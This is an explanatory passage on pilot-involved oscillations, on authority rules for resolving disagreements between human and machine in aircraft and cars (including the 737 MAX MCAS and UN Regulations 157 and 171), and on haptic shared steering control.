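Sweden's JAS 39 fighter had two early accidents of this kind. The first was an oscillation on a landing approach. The second, at a public display over Stockholm in 1993, began when the pilot rolled sharply to level the wings. This drove the control surfaces to the limit of their travel and then of their speed. The aircraft rolled further than he expected, so he reversed the stick, which saturated the surfaces more deeply. Because pitch and roll depended on the same saturated actuators, the delay in responding to pitch commands grew from under 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds.

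If the pilot's delay was 0.2 seconds, the loop's highest stable crossover frequency fell from over 5 radians per second to about 1.6. The nose pitched up steeply and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds, without injury to himself or the crowd. The Council classifies the event as ultimately non-oscillatory because the initial roll oscillation gave way to a single runaway pitch-up. A test that detects only repeated oscillations would have missed that pitch-up.

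### When the intervention changes the aircraft

In the JAS 39, a large command changed how the aircraft responded. A pilot can also cause such a change by switching something off. In January 1960, an early T-38 trainer began a small, fast pitch oscillation. The pilot was applying no force to the stick, so the pilot was not contributing to it. The oscillation came from the aircraft's stability augmentation system, an automatic loop meant to damp such motion.

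The pilot switched the system off, a sensible response to the fault, and used the stick to counter the upset that followed. A new oscillation started at 1.2 cycles per second. It reached 5 g in each direction within about a cycle, climbed to 8 g, close to the airframe's design limit, and stopped when the pilot stopped controlling the aircraft.

Switching off the stability system stopped the first oscillation but also changed how the aircraft responded to the pilot. The Council also lists the control linkage and its bobweight, a weight that pulls on the stick as the g-force rises, as part of the event. The frequency, 7.4 radians per second, is above the usual range for pilots correcting a visible error but within the range for pilots moving the stick in time with the aircraft.

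The YF-22 pilot was climbing away from a low pass at about 40 feet when he raised the landing gear. This was not a correction, but it made the control system switch automatically to a setting in which the same stick movement commanded a much faster pitch. Small stick movements now took the tail close to its rate limit, and after four or five oscillations the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot escaped. He had at first thought the oscillation was a mechanical failure, but the investigation found nothing broken.

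A control system can contain a similar jump without switching modes. Fly-by-wire designers commonly give the stick a low gain $K_1$ near the centre, for precision, and a higher gain $K_2$ beyond some deflection $a$. For a stick movement of size $A$ beyond that point, the overall gain is

$$K = \frac{K_1 a + K_2(A-a)}{A}$$

The Council takes $K_2 = 3K_1$ as a typical moderate value, and says that when a pilot is tracking closely, the gain can usually rise by 50% before the loop oscillates. Setting $K = 1.5K_1$ gives $A = 1.33a$, so a pilot working near the edge of the precise region needs to move the stick only a third further to start an oscillation.

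An autopilot can hide a change in how an aircraft handles until a person takes over. An ATR 72 airliner that crashed in October 1994 had flown through severe icing, which is thought to have degraded its roll control while the autopilot compensated. When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots never regained stable flight. A person who takes over in such conditions at first keeps using the gain and timing that suited the aircraft as they last knew it.

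### Olympic Airways Flight 3838

Flight 3838 was a Falcon 900B jet carrying Greek government passengers from Athens to Bucharest in September 1999. According to the Romanian Civil Aviation Inspectorate's *Final Report on the Accident of the Falcon 900B registered SX-ECH* (2000), the jet began pitching while the autopilot was still engaged, and the crew's overriding of the autopilot was one of four causes. The accident was therefore not simply a case of the pilot over-controlling after the autopilot disconnected.

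During the climb out of Athens, a warning light marked "PITCH FEEL" came on. It was the warning for a unit that makes the control column stiffer at high speed, so that a given push does not move the elevators too far. The pilot disengaged the autopilot, checked the force needed to move the column, and re-engaged the autopilot. The light had come on during earlier flights, and the crew said that ground engineers had told them not to expect a problem. The investigators concluded that the unit had failed in its low-speed position, which left the column too light for high-speed flight.

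During the descent, the speed rose from 240 to 332 knots. About three or four seconds before the recorder showed the autopilot disengaged, the horizontal stabiliser moved in the nose-down direction. The control column moved the other way and the nose rose slightly. This fits a pilot pulling up while the autopilot trimmed against him. In the last second before disengagement, the vertical acceleration dipped to 0.79 g and then jumped to 2.54 g in less than half a second, with no turbulence to explain it.

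The flight recorder's data was not enough to determine what happened in that second, because the recorder stored the autopilot's status but not the reason for a disconnection, and it sampled the column only once a second. The investigators therefore used another second and a half of data from the flight guidance computers.

Over the next 24 seconds the aircraft went through ten pitch oscillations, with peaks of +4.7 g and −3.26 g. They averaged one every 2.4 seconds, or 2.6 radians per second, which is within the usual range for a pilot correcting a visible error. The motion threw passengers without seat belts against the ceiling, and seven of them died. The aircraft landed normally with minor structural damage.

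Less than four weeks later, another Falcon 900B was descending at 355 knots in the United States when the co-pilot pulled back to level off without disengaging the autopilot. The nose rose more than four degrees in one second, then dropped as the autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft then oscillated repeatedly between +3.3 g and −1.2 g. In both flights, the pilot applied increasing force against the autopilot's resistance and was still applying it when the resistance stopped.

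### Design fault or pilot error

The National Research Council argues that most severe oscillations involving a pilot result from the aircraft's design, especially that of its flight control system, because the aircraft's response leads the pilot into actions that make matters worse. An oscillation that stops when the pilot lets go looks like the pilot's fault, since an aircraft left to its control system ordinarily stays stable. Investigators can often find, afterwards, a sequence of actions that would have avoided the accident, but a pilot usually cannot work it out and carry it out in the seconds available. The Council therefore reads PIO as "pilot-involved" instead of "pilot-induced" oscillation.

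This is a judgement, and the Council doesn't count events by cause. Its tables list notable cases, many poorly documented, so they can't show what proportion of events each cause accounts for. A redesign that fixed the problem in a particular aircraft is also weak evidence, because different pilot behaviour might have prevented the same event. A fairer test would change the machine while keeping the same pilots.

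Henshaw and Sanner's experiment in *Analysis and Design of Hybrid AI/Control Systems* found a similar problem, caused by excessive gain and lag without rate limiting. Four experienced pilots docked an underwater mock-up of a small spacecraft six times with each of five attitude controllers. The stiffest controller was the most accurate when it followed a programmed path by itself, and it settled after a step command with only 7% overshoot. With the pilots, it produced the worst docking results on a measure that combined effort and time. Video recordings showed pilots fighting an oscillation that neither they nor the controller produced alone. Although only four pilots took part, the experiment shows that the controller that performs best by itself can perform worst with a human pilot. Henshaw and Sanner warn that a software agent in the pilot's place could have the same problem.

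Tests of the Boeing 777 produced similar evidence from a full-sized aircraft. After an oscillation at touchdown in 1994, test pilots tried to reach and hold a precise nose angle while rolling along the runway. A small oscillation developed in the normal control mode, but in a simpler backup mode the task was much easier and no oscillation appeared.

About ten Airbus A320 crews had trouble controlling roll when landing in gusty wind with the flaps at an intermediate setting, and Airbus wrote a software change that made the aircraft less sensitive to the stick. Northwest Airlines had not installed it when one of its A320s rolled from side to side for 30 seconds on approach to Washington in 1995. The captain reported an uncommanded roll, but the recorder showed that he had made 12 large, rapid stick movements. Airlines reported no further problems after installing the change.

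In other cases, responsibility is more evenly divided. The YF-22 crew had left thrust vectoring on at low altitude, although the test procedures required them to switch it off. The first five pilots to fly the 777 all landed it without difficulty, so individual technique matters even when the design has a weakness. On Flight 3838, the Inspectorate cited the override, the inputs on the column, the unfastened seat belts and poor assessment of the pitch-feel fault. David Learmount of Flightglobal reported that a leaked Greek study put the pitch-feel fault first but also said the pilots had dismissed the light as a false warning. The airline sued the aircraft's maker over alleged manufacturing and manual errors, according to AIN's *Manufacturers fingered in Greek Falcon 900 upset* (2007), but the airline had its own liability at stake.

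The Council's argument is therefore stronger as advice about where to intervene than as a statistic about blame. Designers can remove a delay or a jump in gain for every pilot at once, while a pilot at 40 feet cannot safely let go and wait for the aircraft to settle. After Flight 3838, the French authorities addressed both the aircraft and its pilots. They limited the jet's speed to 260 knots whenever the feel unit has failed, and they reminded pilots of the basic technique for flying with the autopilot engaged.

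### Remedies and what they cost

Less delay helps in every category, but some delay comes from filters the aircraft needs. Engineers fixed the C-17's roll oscillation partly by lowering its gain and removing unnecessary filters. On the 777, pilots' sharp control movements made the airframe bend back and forth at about 3 cycles per second, and engineers fixed this by adding a filter, which delays the pilot's commands. Lowering the gain also has a drawback, because an aircraft that responds sluggishly is hard to control precisely.

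An extra tenth of a second of delay can matter. In a test on a research helicopter, raising the delay from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds produced a clear tendency to oscillate and worsened the pilot's rating from 5 to 7, on a scale where 10 is worst. The Council cautions that the aircraft's motion may also have shaken the pilot's arm, moving the stick, and that this could have mattered more than the delay.

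For rate limits, the National Research Council prefers a design in which commands can never exceed the actuator's maximum speed. This requires either faster actuators, which add weight and need more hydraulic power, or smaller commands, which make the aircraft less agile. Designers can instead put a rate limit in the software, ahead of the actuator, to reserve some of the actuator's speed for automatic stabilisation. The pilot still experiences the lag, which follows the same formula with the software's limit in place of $R$.

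A related delay comes from integrators, the parts of a control system that add up a command over time. If an integrator keeps adding after the surface has reached its limit, the surface won't reverse until the integrator has subtracted the surplus. Capping the integrator's output prevents this, but the integrator then cannot move the surface through its full travel.

Pilots would be more likely to ease off if they could feel when the actuator reached its limit. Designers can program a fly-by-wire stick to stiffen when the actuator saturates, or to move with the surface. But such sticks need motors and space, while cockpit designers have been moving towards small, light sticks that hardly move. An artificial feel system can also fail, as it did on Flight 3838, where the column felt lighter than it should have at that speed.

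Phase-compensating filters reduce the lag itself. The simplest kind reverses the surface as soon as the pilot reverses the stick, instead of waiting for the surface to catch up with the command. In the example of the 20-degree command, the 58 degrees of lag would disappear, though the surface would still travel only 10.5 degrees. However, the surface no longer matches the stick's position, so after an uneven movement the two can be several degrees apart, and the filter has to bring them back together gradually. The Council mentions a nonlinear scheme with the same general purpose for the JAS 39 and says that alternative schemes had shown some merit in flight demonstrations, but it gives no figures.

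The Council recommends few modes, smooth transitions between them, and behaviour that stays the same across as much of the flight as possible. Designers who follow this advice give up some of the benefit of tailoring the controls to each task. Gradual transitions are meant to make mode changes easier for the pilot, but they take time, and the aircraft's response keeps changing throughout. If the pilot has just taken over because something is wrong, a slow transition may prolong the difficulty.

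### Testing with demanding tasks and sudden takeovers

Ordinary flying rarely exposes these faults because it rarely demands high gain. The Council recommends tasks that demand it, such as refuelling without touching the edge of the basket, landing after a last-second change of runway, or holding an exact nose angle in turbulence. To test transitions, it lists overriding and disconnecting the autopilot in difficult conditions. Something similar happened on both Falcon flights two years later. A carmaker could run an equivalent test by having a test driver pull hard against the lane keeper until it disengages, then recording the car's path for several seconds.

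Saab developed a harsher procedure called the "klonk" method. The pilot pushes the stick to its stop in pitch, holds it, and then slams it to the opposite stop, reversing again each time the aircraft reaches the extreme of its previous swing. At each reversal the pilot also throws the stick to full roll and then slowly eases the roll off. The test is whether the aircraft is still controllable after, say, ten such movements. No pilot would normally fly like this, but the procedure builds up the same growing delay as in the second JAS 39 accident. The Council rejects "A pilot would never do that" as a reason to leave a case out.

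The choice of pilots also matters, because test pilots adapt to a flawed aircraft quickly and without noticing. On the 777, customers' pilots were the first to encounter several kinds of oscillation, which Boeing's pilots could then usually reproduce. Airbus tried to include pilots new to the aircraft, test pilots not prone to oscillations, and pilots who had experienced oscillations.

Such testing is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so much of it has to happen in simulators, which can miss the problem. Investigators could not reproduce the YF-22 oscillation with a pilot in a simulator. A 777 simulator did contain the fault, but there it made the pilot's work harder and less precise instead of causing an oscillation. Calculation was of limited help in 1997, when the National Research Council found no validated criteria for predicting Category II or III events. It also found that the US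 aviation regulator had no structured criteria for assessing such events when certifying aircraft.

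## Who prevails when human and machine disagree

Saab's klonk method shows whether an aircraft stays controllable under violent commands. Designers also have to decide whose commands the machine should follow. A steering motor can follow only one command at a time, so when the driver and the controller give different ones, whichever command reaches the motor has authority. An authority rule determines in advance which command that will be, because there is no time to work it out during a swerve.

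Authority applies to a particular actuator at a particular moment. A driver can have authority over the brakes but not the steering, or gain it and lose it two seconds later. Authority is also separate from responsibility, since a court could hold a driver responsible for a car even if the driver was unable to overrule its steering.

Any rule for whether the driver or the car prevails is hard to apply when a deliberate correction resembles an accidental movement. For example, a car with automated steering is in the middle of a motorway lane when the driver's hands turn the wheel left and the car heads for the line. The driver may have seen a strip of lorry tyre that the camera missed, or may have fallen asleep with an arm hanging from the wheel. For the first few tenths of a second, the steering column sensor may record much the same thing in both cases.

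### Four rules for one ambiguous pull

Let $h$ be the driver's command, $m$ the machine's, and $u$ the command that reaches the steering motor. If the human always wins, $u = h$ whenever the driver's force passes some threshold, and $u = m$ otherwise. If the machine wins at a safety limit, it passes on the driver's command as long as that lies within a range it predicts to be safe, and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe value:

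$$u = \min(\max(h,\, u_{\min}),\, u_{\max})$$

A blending rule takes a weighted average, $u = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)m$. Under a last-input rule, $u$ is whichever command changed most recently.

| Rule | The driver is avoiding debris | The driver is asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Human always wins | The car misses the debris | The car leaves the lane |
| Machine wins at a safety limit | Depends on whether crossing the line counts as unsafe | Depends on the same thing |
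| Blend | The car may hit the debris | The car leaves the lane more slowly |
| Last input wins | The car swerves until the machine issues a new command | The car drifts until the machine issues a new command |

Blending sounds like a fair compromise, but the average of two sensible paths can be a bad one. Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and the debris, 0.6 metres wide, lies in the middle of the lane. To miss it, the car must move at least 1.2 metres sideways. The driver steers for 1.5 metres, the lane keeper steers for zero, and with equal weights the car moves 0.75 metres and hits the debris. For the sleeping driver, equal weights would halve a sideways drift of 0.5 metres per second. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, the wheels would then reach the line after 3.6 seconds instead of 1.8. That leaves more time for an alarm to wake the driver, but the car still crosses the line. (When the two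 blend forces through a shared wheel, the driver can at least feel the resistance and push harder.)

How well a safety limit works depends on how it defines safe. If the limit is the lane marking, the car stops a sleeping driver from drifting out of the lane, but it also stops an alert driver from steering around debris. If the limit is a collision with something the sensors have detected, both drivers can cross into an empty lane, and the sleeping driver may continue towards a barrier.

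No rule that looks only at the steering command can treat the two drivers differently, so the machine needs other evidence about which one it has. Let $p$ be the probability, given everything the sensors record, that the pull is deliberate. Let $B$ be the harm from blocking a deliberate swerve and $Y$ the harm from yielding to a sleeping driver. Yielding does less harm on average when

$$p\,B > (1-p)\,Y, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{Y}{Y+B}$$

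If the two harms are equal, the machine should yield whenever the pull is more likely deliberate than not. Suppose that 19 out of 20 strong pulls across a line are deliberate. The machine should then yield unless it has evidence at least 19 times as likely to come from a sleeping driver as from a waking one. Two seconds of closed eyes could be strong enough evidence.

The force of the pull probably could not distinguish a deliberate correction from the weight of a slumped arm. An adult's arm makes up about 5% of body weight, so an 80-kilogram driver's arm weighs roughly 40 newtons. If most of that weight hung from one side of the steering wheel, it would come close to 50 newtons, the most force that European and UN rules allow lane assistance to require before it yields to the driver. It could overrule a system that the manufacturer had set to yield more easily. Requiring the pull to last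 for some minimum time filters out a bump or a sneeze, but a slumped arm may pull on the wheel for longer than a driver making a quick swerve.

### What an override must specify

A rule that the human always wins leaves most design decisions open, starting with which input counts as an override and how hard and how long a person must push. A low threshold means an accidental knock can switch off the automated steering, while a high one means the vehicle may lurch when the system releases control.

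Designers also have to choose whether the driver's override suspends the automation or cancels it. If it only suspends lane keeping, the driver has to expect the system to start steering again on its own, whereas after a cancellation the system stays off and the driver has to notice that it is no longer steering.

A separate question is whether braking should turn off automated steering as well as speed control. Suppose a driver with both hands in their lap brakes for the debris. If braking turns off both, nothing is steering the car during a hard stop. If it turns off only speed control, the driver may wrongly believe the whole system is off.

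The rule for when the machine resumes control is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose a driver pulls out to pass a cyclist and relaxes pressure on the wheel once the car has moved over. A lane keeper that resumes as soon as the force drops will steer back while the cyclist is still alongside. One that waits until the car is near the lane centre again would avoid this, but it would also stay off if the driver pulled out and then lost concentration.

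With a learned controller, engineers can keep the authority rule outside the trained network. A short hand-written program receives the network's command and the driver's, applies the rule, and passes one command on. Engineers can test this program on every combination of inputs, which they can't do with the network. But some of those inputs, such as whether the driver's eyes are open or whether a collision is close, often come from trained networks, so the program can still act on a wrong estimate.

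### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot with go-around mode still active, while the first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent.

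Two surfaces on the tail of an A300 control its pitch. The control column moves the elevators, the hinged panels at the rear edge of the horizontal stabiliser. The autopilot can also tilt the whole stabiliser, which is larger and has a stronger effect. As the first officer pushed the nose down with the elevators, the autopilot tilted the stabiliser from about 5 degrees nose-up to about 12, close to its limit.

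None of the four rules describes this arrangement. The first officer controlled one surface and the autopilot controlled the other, so each got the movement it commanded. For a while the two movements largely cancelled out, so the aircraft's path gave the crew little sign of how far the commands had diverged.

The crew then disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had left it. Automatic stall protection raised the engines to high thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and tried to stop the climb, then decided to go around. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

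In most autopilot modes, a hard push on the column would have disconnected the autopilot, but in go-around mode it did not. Airbus had recommended a modification to add this disconnection, but the airline had not yet installed it. Making an autopilot hard to disconnect by accident near the ground may be reasonable, but if it stays on while the pilot pushes, it must not keep trimming against the push.

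On Olympic Airways Flight 3838, five years after Flight 140, the danger came when the autopilot's resistance suddenly stopped. On Flight 140, the trim the autopilot had applied stayed in place after it disengaged. An override therefore also has to specify what happens to anything the machine has built up over time, such as trim or the contents of an integrator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two.

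On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave a reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used the electric trim switches on his control wheel to stop it and bring the nose back up. MCAS could activate again five seconds after he released the switches, and it did. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

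The pilots could override MCAS by pressing the trim switches, but it regained authority whenever they stopped. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. If a pilot trimmed back only 2 degrees after each full activation, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees further nose-down after five activations. The pilot would have overridden MCAS every time and still lost control of the aircraft. A system that reactivates after each correction therefore needs a limit on its total effect as well as on each action.

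Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but the designers had disabled this interruption for MCAS because the function was meant to work while a pilot was pulling. Experienced 737 pilots were therefore used to an override that no longer worked, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals.

Two switches could cut all electric power to the trim. A different crew had used them on the same Lion Air aircraft the previous day and reached their destination. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used them, in March 2019, but by then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying fast. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the motor the crew needed to move the stabiliser back, and the air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew restored the electric power, MCAS acted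 again, and all 157 people on board died.

Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle rises too high. The new version also cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column. Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely, and the other two changes let the pilots prevail if one happens anyway.

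### Overrides in assisted and automated cars

The UN rules have long favoured the driver over ordinary steering assistance. The 2008 text of UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, as published by EUR-Lex, allows the driver to override assistance at all times by deliberate action, for example to avoid an unforeseen object in the road. For systems that steer automatically in an emergency, a 2018 UNECE amendment limits the force a driver needs to override them to 50 newtons.

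Later regulations differ by whether a person or the system is driving. Regulation 171 covers systems that assist a driver who watches the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 lane keeping, in which the system drives at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between directions of travel.

| Question | Regulation 171 (driver supervises) | Regulation 157 (system drives) |
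|---|---|---|
| How hard must the driver steer? | No more than 50 newtons | Past a threshold of force and duration that varies with the driver's attentiveness |
| What happens to the steering automation? | It gives way, and may stay active | It switches off |
| What if the driver brakes harder than the system? | Speed assistance stops until the driver reactivates it | The whole system switches off if the driver is holding the wheel |
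| What if the driver accelerates? | Speed assistance gives way, then resumes | The driver may be able to override it, but not so as to make the system breach the regulation |
| Can the system resist the driver? | Driver input has priority | Yes, if it detects that the input risks an imminent collision |

Regulation 171 suits a driver who makes many small corrections and wants help again afterwards. It does not specify how long the system must wait, or where the car must be on the road, before steering assistance resumes, so the manufacturer has to decide what happens when the driver relaxes their grip on the wheel beside a cyclist. UNECE does require manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between the active and standby modes, but that would not stop a lane-keeping system from resuming once at the wrong moment.

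Under Regulation 157, pressing the brake or accelerator past a set threshold triggers a request for the driver to take over, but it switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel. Similarly, when the driver uses the off switch, the car must ensure that the driver is in control of the steering at that moment. After the system switches off, a corrective steering function may fade out its support gradually, which reduces the risk of the sudden release that hurt passengers on Flight 3838.

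A turn signal also has a different effect at Level 3. In a Kia, it cancels lane keeping so that the driver can cross the line. Under Regulation 157, it triggers a request for the driver to take over, because the system is driving and the signal suggests that the driver wants to.

Under Regulation 157, the system also considers the driver's attention when interpreting a pull on the wheel. It may count the driver as attentive if it confirms that the driver is looking at the road ahead or the mirrors, or that the driver's head movements are directed mainly at driving. The manufacturer chooses how the threshold varies and must justify the choice to the testing authority. A sensible design would presumably yield to a light pull from a driver watching the road and require a stronger one from a driver whose eyes are closed. That would give some protection when the driver is asleep without preventing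 a driver who has seen the debris from taking over.

But attention sensors can miss a driver who daydreams while looking straight ahead. UNECE acknowledges in Regulation 171 that driver monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly assess whether a person is mentally engaged in driving.

The warnings in Regulation 171 are also much slower than the drift. Above 10 kilometres per hour, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds and escalate the warning within another three. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin to stop by itself within ten seconds of the first escalation. At 100 kilometres per hour, it could travel 500 metres in those 18 seconds, while the drift described earlier reaches the line in 1.8 seconds. The regulation therefore also requires a separate lane-departure system, although that system need only warn the driver.

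Consumer tests can reward designs that the law merely permits. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, gives credit to lane-centring systems that stay on when the driver steers, because it is concerned that drivers who lose assistance every time they steer will learn not to steer. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gives credit in its 2026 scheme for linking a car's warnings and interventions to what its driver monitoring detects. This encourages manufacturers to equip cars that a person still drives with the kind of attention-dependent rule that Regulation 157 requires at Level 3.

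### When the car should prevail

People make mistakes too, and some automatic interventions prevent many crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as the same models without them. The institute also found that electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, roughly halved the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash.

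These effects are large enough to rule out a principle that the machine should never act without the driver's consent, but they are weaker evidence about who should prevail in a disagreement. In a typical rear-end crash, the driver has braked late or not at all, so emergency braking supplies a missing command. Stability control helps the car turn in the direction the driver is steering, and takes control only of the brakes and engine. Neither result measures what happens when a car blocks a deliberate action by an attentive driver. Crash counts also omit the times when a car braked unnecessarily and the driver had to deal with it.

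UN rules protect safety functions such as emergency braking from more convenience-oriented ones. An active Regulation 171 system must not switch off emergency braking. Under Regulation 157, emergency braking and stability control stay available after automated lane keeping has switched off, so a driver who takes over the steering still has both.

Regulation 157 goes further and lets the system reduce or suppress any driver input that it has found to create an imminent collision risk, although the regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system "at any time". During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed.

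The regulation counts a collision as imminent if avoiding it would take braking of at least 5 metres per second squared. For a stationary obstacle and a car travelling at speed $v$, that corresponds to a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5}$$

This distance is 40 metres at 72 km/h and about 130 metres at 130 km/h. If a drowsy driver drifted across the line on an empty motorway, the condition would not be met until the car was on course to hit something within that distance. Until then, the variable threshold is the only protection the override rules give.

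The exception works well if the driver is about to steer into a lorry they have not noticed. It is harder to defend if the driver is swerving to avoid something the sensors have missed, because the system then compares a collision it can detect with staying in a lane it wrongly classifies as empty. Holding the car in its lane is probably still the better choice if the object there is a strip of tyre, but it may not be if the object is a person who has fallen from a motorcycle.

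This is the same weakness as in MCAS, which had authority because one faulty sensor falsely indicated a danger. The comparison has limits, because MCAS acted repeatedly over several minutes, while a swerve is over in seconds. It nevertheless suggests giving the machine authority only for dangers that independent sensors agree on, and limiting how long and how hard the machine can resist. Regulation 157 sets no such limit on the suppression of driver input, although the approval authority examines the system's safety as a whole.

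### Cars that may ignore the wheel

In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum approved global rules for fully automated driving that could shift more authority to the machine. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm summary of the draft, lists an example of a safeguard against foreseeable misuse: disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. If the controls were disabled, a passenger who grabbed the wheel in a panic would have no effect on the car.

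This is a defensible rule for a car that has no driver. At Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch the road, so a sudden pull on the wheel is more likely to come from a child, a drunk passenger or someone who has just woken up. That makes $p$, as defined earlier, low but not zero, and with the controls disabled the car can't benefit from a passenger who has seen something it missed. Manufacturers have to support their designs with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an authority or assessor reviews. It would be reasonable to expect the safety case to address situations in which a passenger is right to intervene.

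The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July and says it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. The earliest it can be adopted is therefore the end of January 2027. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, Connected Automated Driving had expected it to take effect in about a month, and also reported that the forum amended around ninety existing regulations to suit automated vehicles.

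People outside the car may also claim control over it. The 2008 text of Regulation 79 raised concerns about who would have primary control if outside signals could steer a vehicle, and it did not allow general approval of such systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*, the UN working group on automated driving lists remote assistance, the processes for switching the automation off, and the transition from automated driving to driver assistance among the existing items that need amendment or improvement. In that transition, a person who has been a passenger becomes responsible for the car again.

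## Sharing the steering wheel through forces

An authority rule selects one of two commands. Haptic (touch-based) shared control instead lets the driver and the machine turn the same wheel at the same time. A motor in the steering column turns the wheel towards the controller's target angle, the driver turns it towards another, and the car follows the wheel. The wheel's final angle depends on how strongly each resists being moved away from its target.

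In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) include a direct link between wheel and car in their definition of the method. They contrast this with an aircraft control that sends the autopilot's command unchanged when the stick is centred and adds the pilot's input when the stick is moved. The stick's position therefore doesn't show what command reaches the aircraft, and they expect pilots to find it hard to tell when and how to disagree with the autopilot. Flight 140 had a worse form of this problem, because the first officer and the autopilot moved different surfaces.

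### The machine as a spring

The simplest controller of this kind acts like a spring between the wheel and the machine's preferred angle $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. If the wheel is at angle $\theta$, the motor's torque, or twisting force, is

$$\tau = K(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta)$$

The stiffness $K$ is the level of haptic authority. If $K$ is zero, the driver steers alone. If it is very large, the driver cannot move the wheel away from the machine's angle and the car in effect steers itself.

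Suppose a lane keeper is steering to hold the wheel straight, while the driver wants it 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) to the left to give a cyclist more room. If $K$ is 8 newton metres per radian, the driver has to apply a steady $8 \times 0.25 = 2$ newton metres for as long as that difference remains. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is about 10.5 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a one-kilogram bag. On the same wheel, the force would not reach the 50 newtons that UN rules allow until the difference was nearly 70 degrees, so a lane keeper can be tiring to drive against even when it is well within the legal limit.

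The driver's arms also behave somewhat like a spring, with a stiffness $K_h$ around the angle $\theta_h$ the driver is aiming for. The wheel comes to rest where the two torques balance:

$$\theta = \frac{K_h\,\theta_h + K\,\theta_{\text{ref}}}{K_h + K}$$

This is a weighted average of two commands, like the blending rule, but here the driver can change the weights during the disagreement. The table continues the example, with the lane keeper's angle at zero.

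| What the driver does | Arm stiffness (N·m/rad) | Angle aimed for | Where the wheel settles | Torque held | Where the wheel goes if the motor lets go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers as usual | 8 | 0.25 rad | 0.125 rad | 1 N·m | 0.25 rad |
| Pushes harder | 8 | 0.5 rad | 0.25 rad | 2 N·m | 0.5 rad |
| Stiffens the arms | 72 | 0.25 rad | 0.225 rad | 1.8 N·m | 0.25 rad |

Pushing harder means aiming past the angle the driver wants, while stiffening means tensing opposing muscles so that the wheel stays closer to that angle. Both take about the same torque at the wheel. If the motor suddenly stops applying torque, however, the wheel moves another 14 degrees before the driver can react when the driver is pushing harder (second row), and less than 2 degrees when the driver has stiffened (third row). The ninefold stiffening is only for illustration, and a real driver would probably do some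 of each. Van Driel, Wildenbeest and colleagues report in *Influence of steering wheel stiffness and road width* that drivers stiffen their arms on narrow roads and adapt that stiffness to the feel of the wheel.

A stiffness of 8 is high compared with recent experiments. *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018) used values between about 0.5 and 1.5 newton metres per radian, with the upper limit chosen because people in a pilot study were dissatisfied with anything stiffer. At 1.5, the spring would resist the driver in the example with less than 0.4 newton metres, although Zwaan's controller also applied other torques.

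### The argument for constant contact

Abbink and colleagues trace most trouble with automation to the human not understanding the automation, or to the automation and its engineers not understanding the human. They argue that a shared wheel helps with both problems because the driver always feels what the machine is doing, authority can shift smoothly, and the driver can always override the machine.

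There is good evidence that drivers can use the forces. Abbink and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which drivers with haptic support responded to sudden obstacles at least 0.1 seconds sooner than drivers without it, apparently because their muscles reacted directly to the wheel. If drivers also responded 0.1 seconds sooner during steady steering, they would gain 17 degrees of phase margin at a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second. Abbink and colleagues also cite an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie in which haptic support improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced visual demand by about 29%.

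But a force conveys only the direction and size of a disagreement, not the reason for it. A driver who feels the wheel pull towards the verge can't tell whether the lane keeper has missed the cyclist or has detected an oncoming car. The force may not even convey the size, because designers cap the motor's torque so that the driver can overpower it. With a cap of 1.5 newton metres and a stiffness of 8 newton metres per radian, the torque stops rising at a disagreement of about 11 degrees, and larger disagreements all feel the same.

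Constant contact can also be annoying. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that some participants complained of fighting the system, and that most experiments recorded occasional jumps in force. When Griffiths and Gillespie placed objects in the middle of the path their system was guiding drivers along, drivers hit more of them with support than without it, and worked harder. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises another experiment, by Mulder and Abbink, in which support had the opposite effect on collisions. Drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact with an obstacle, and hit it 15.2% of the time with support and 21.2% without. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two experiments is whether the machine's own path went around the obstacle.

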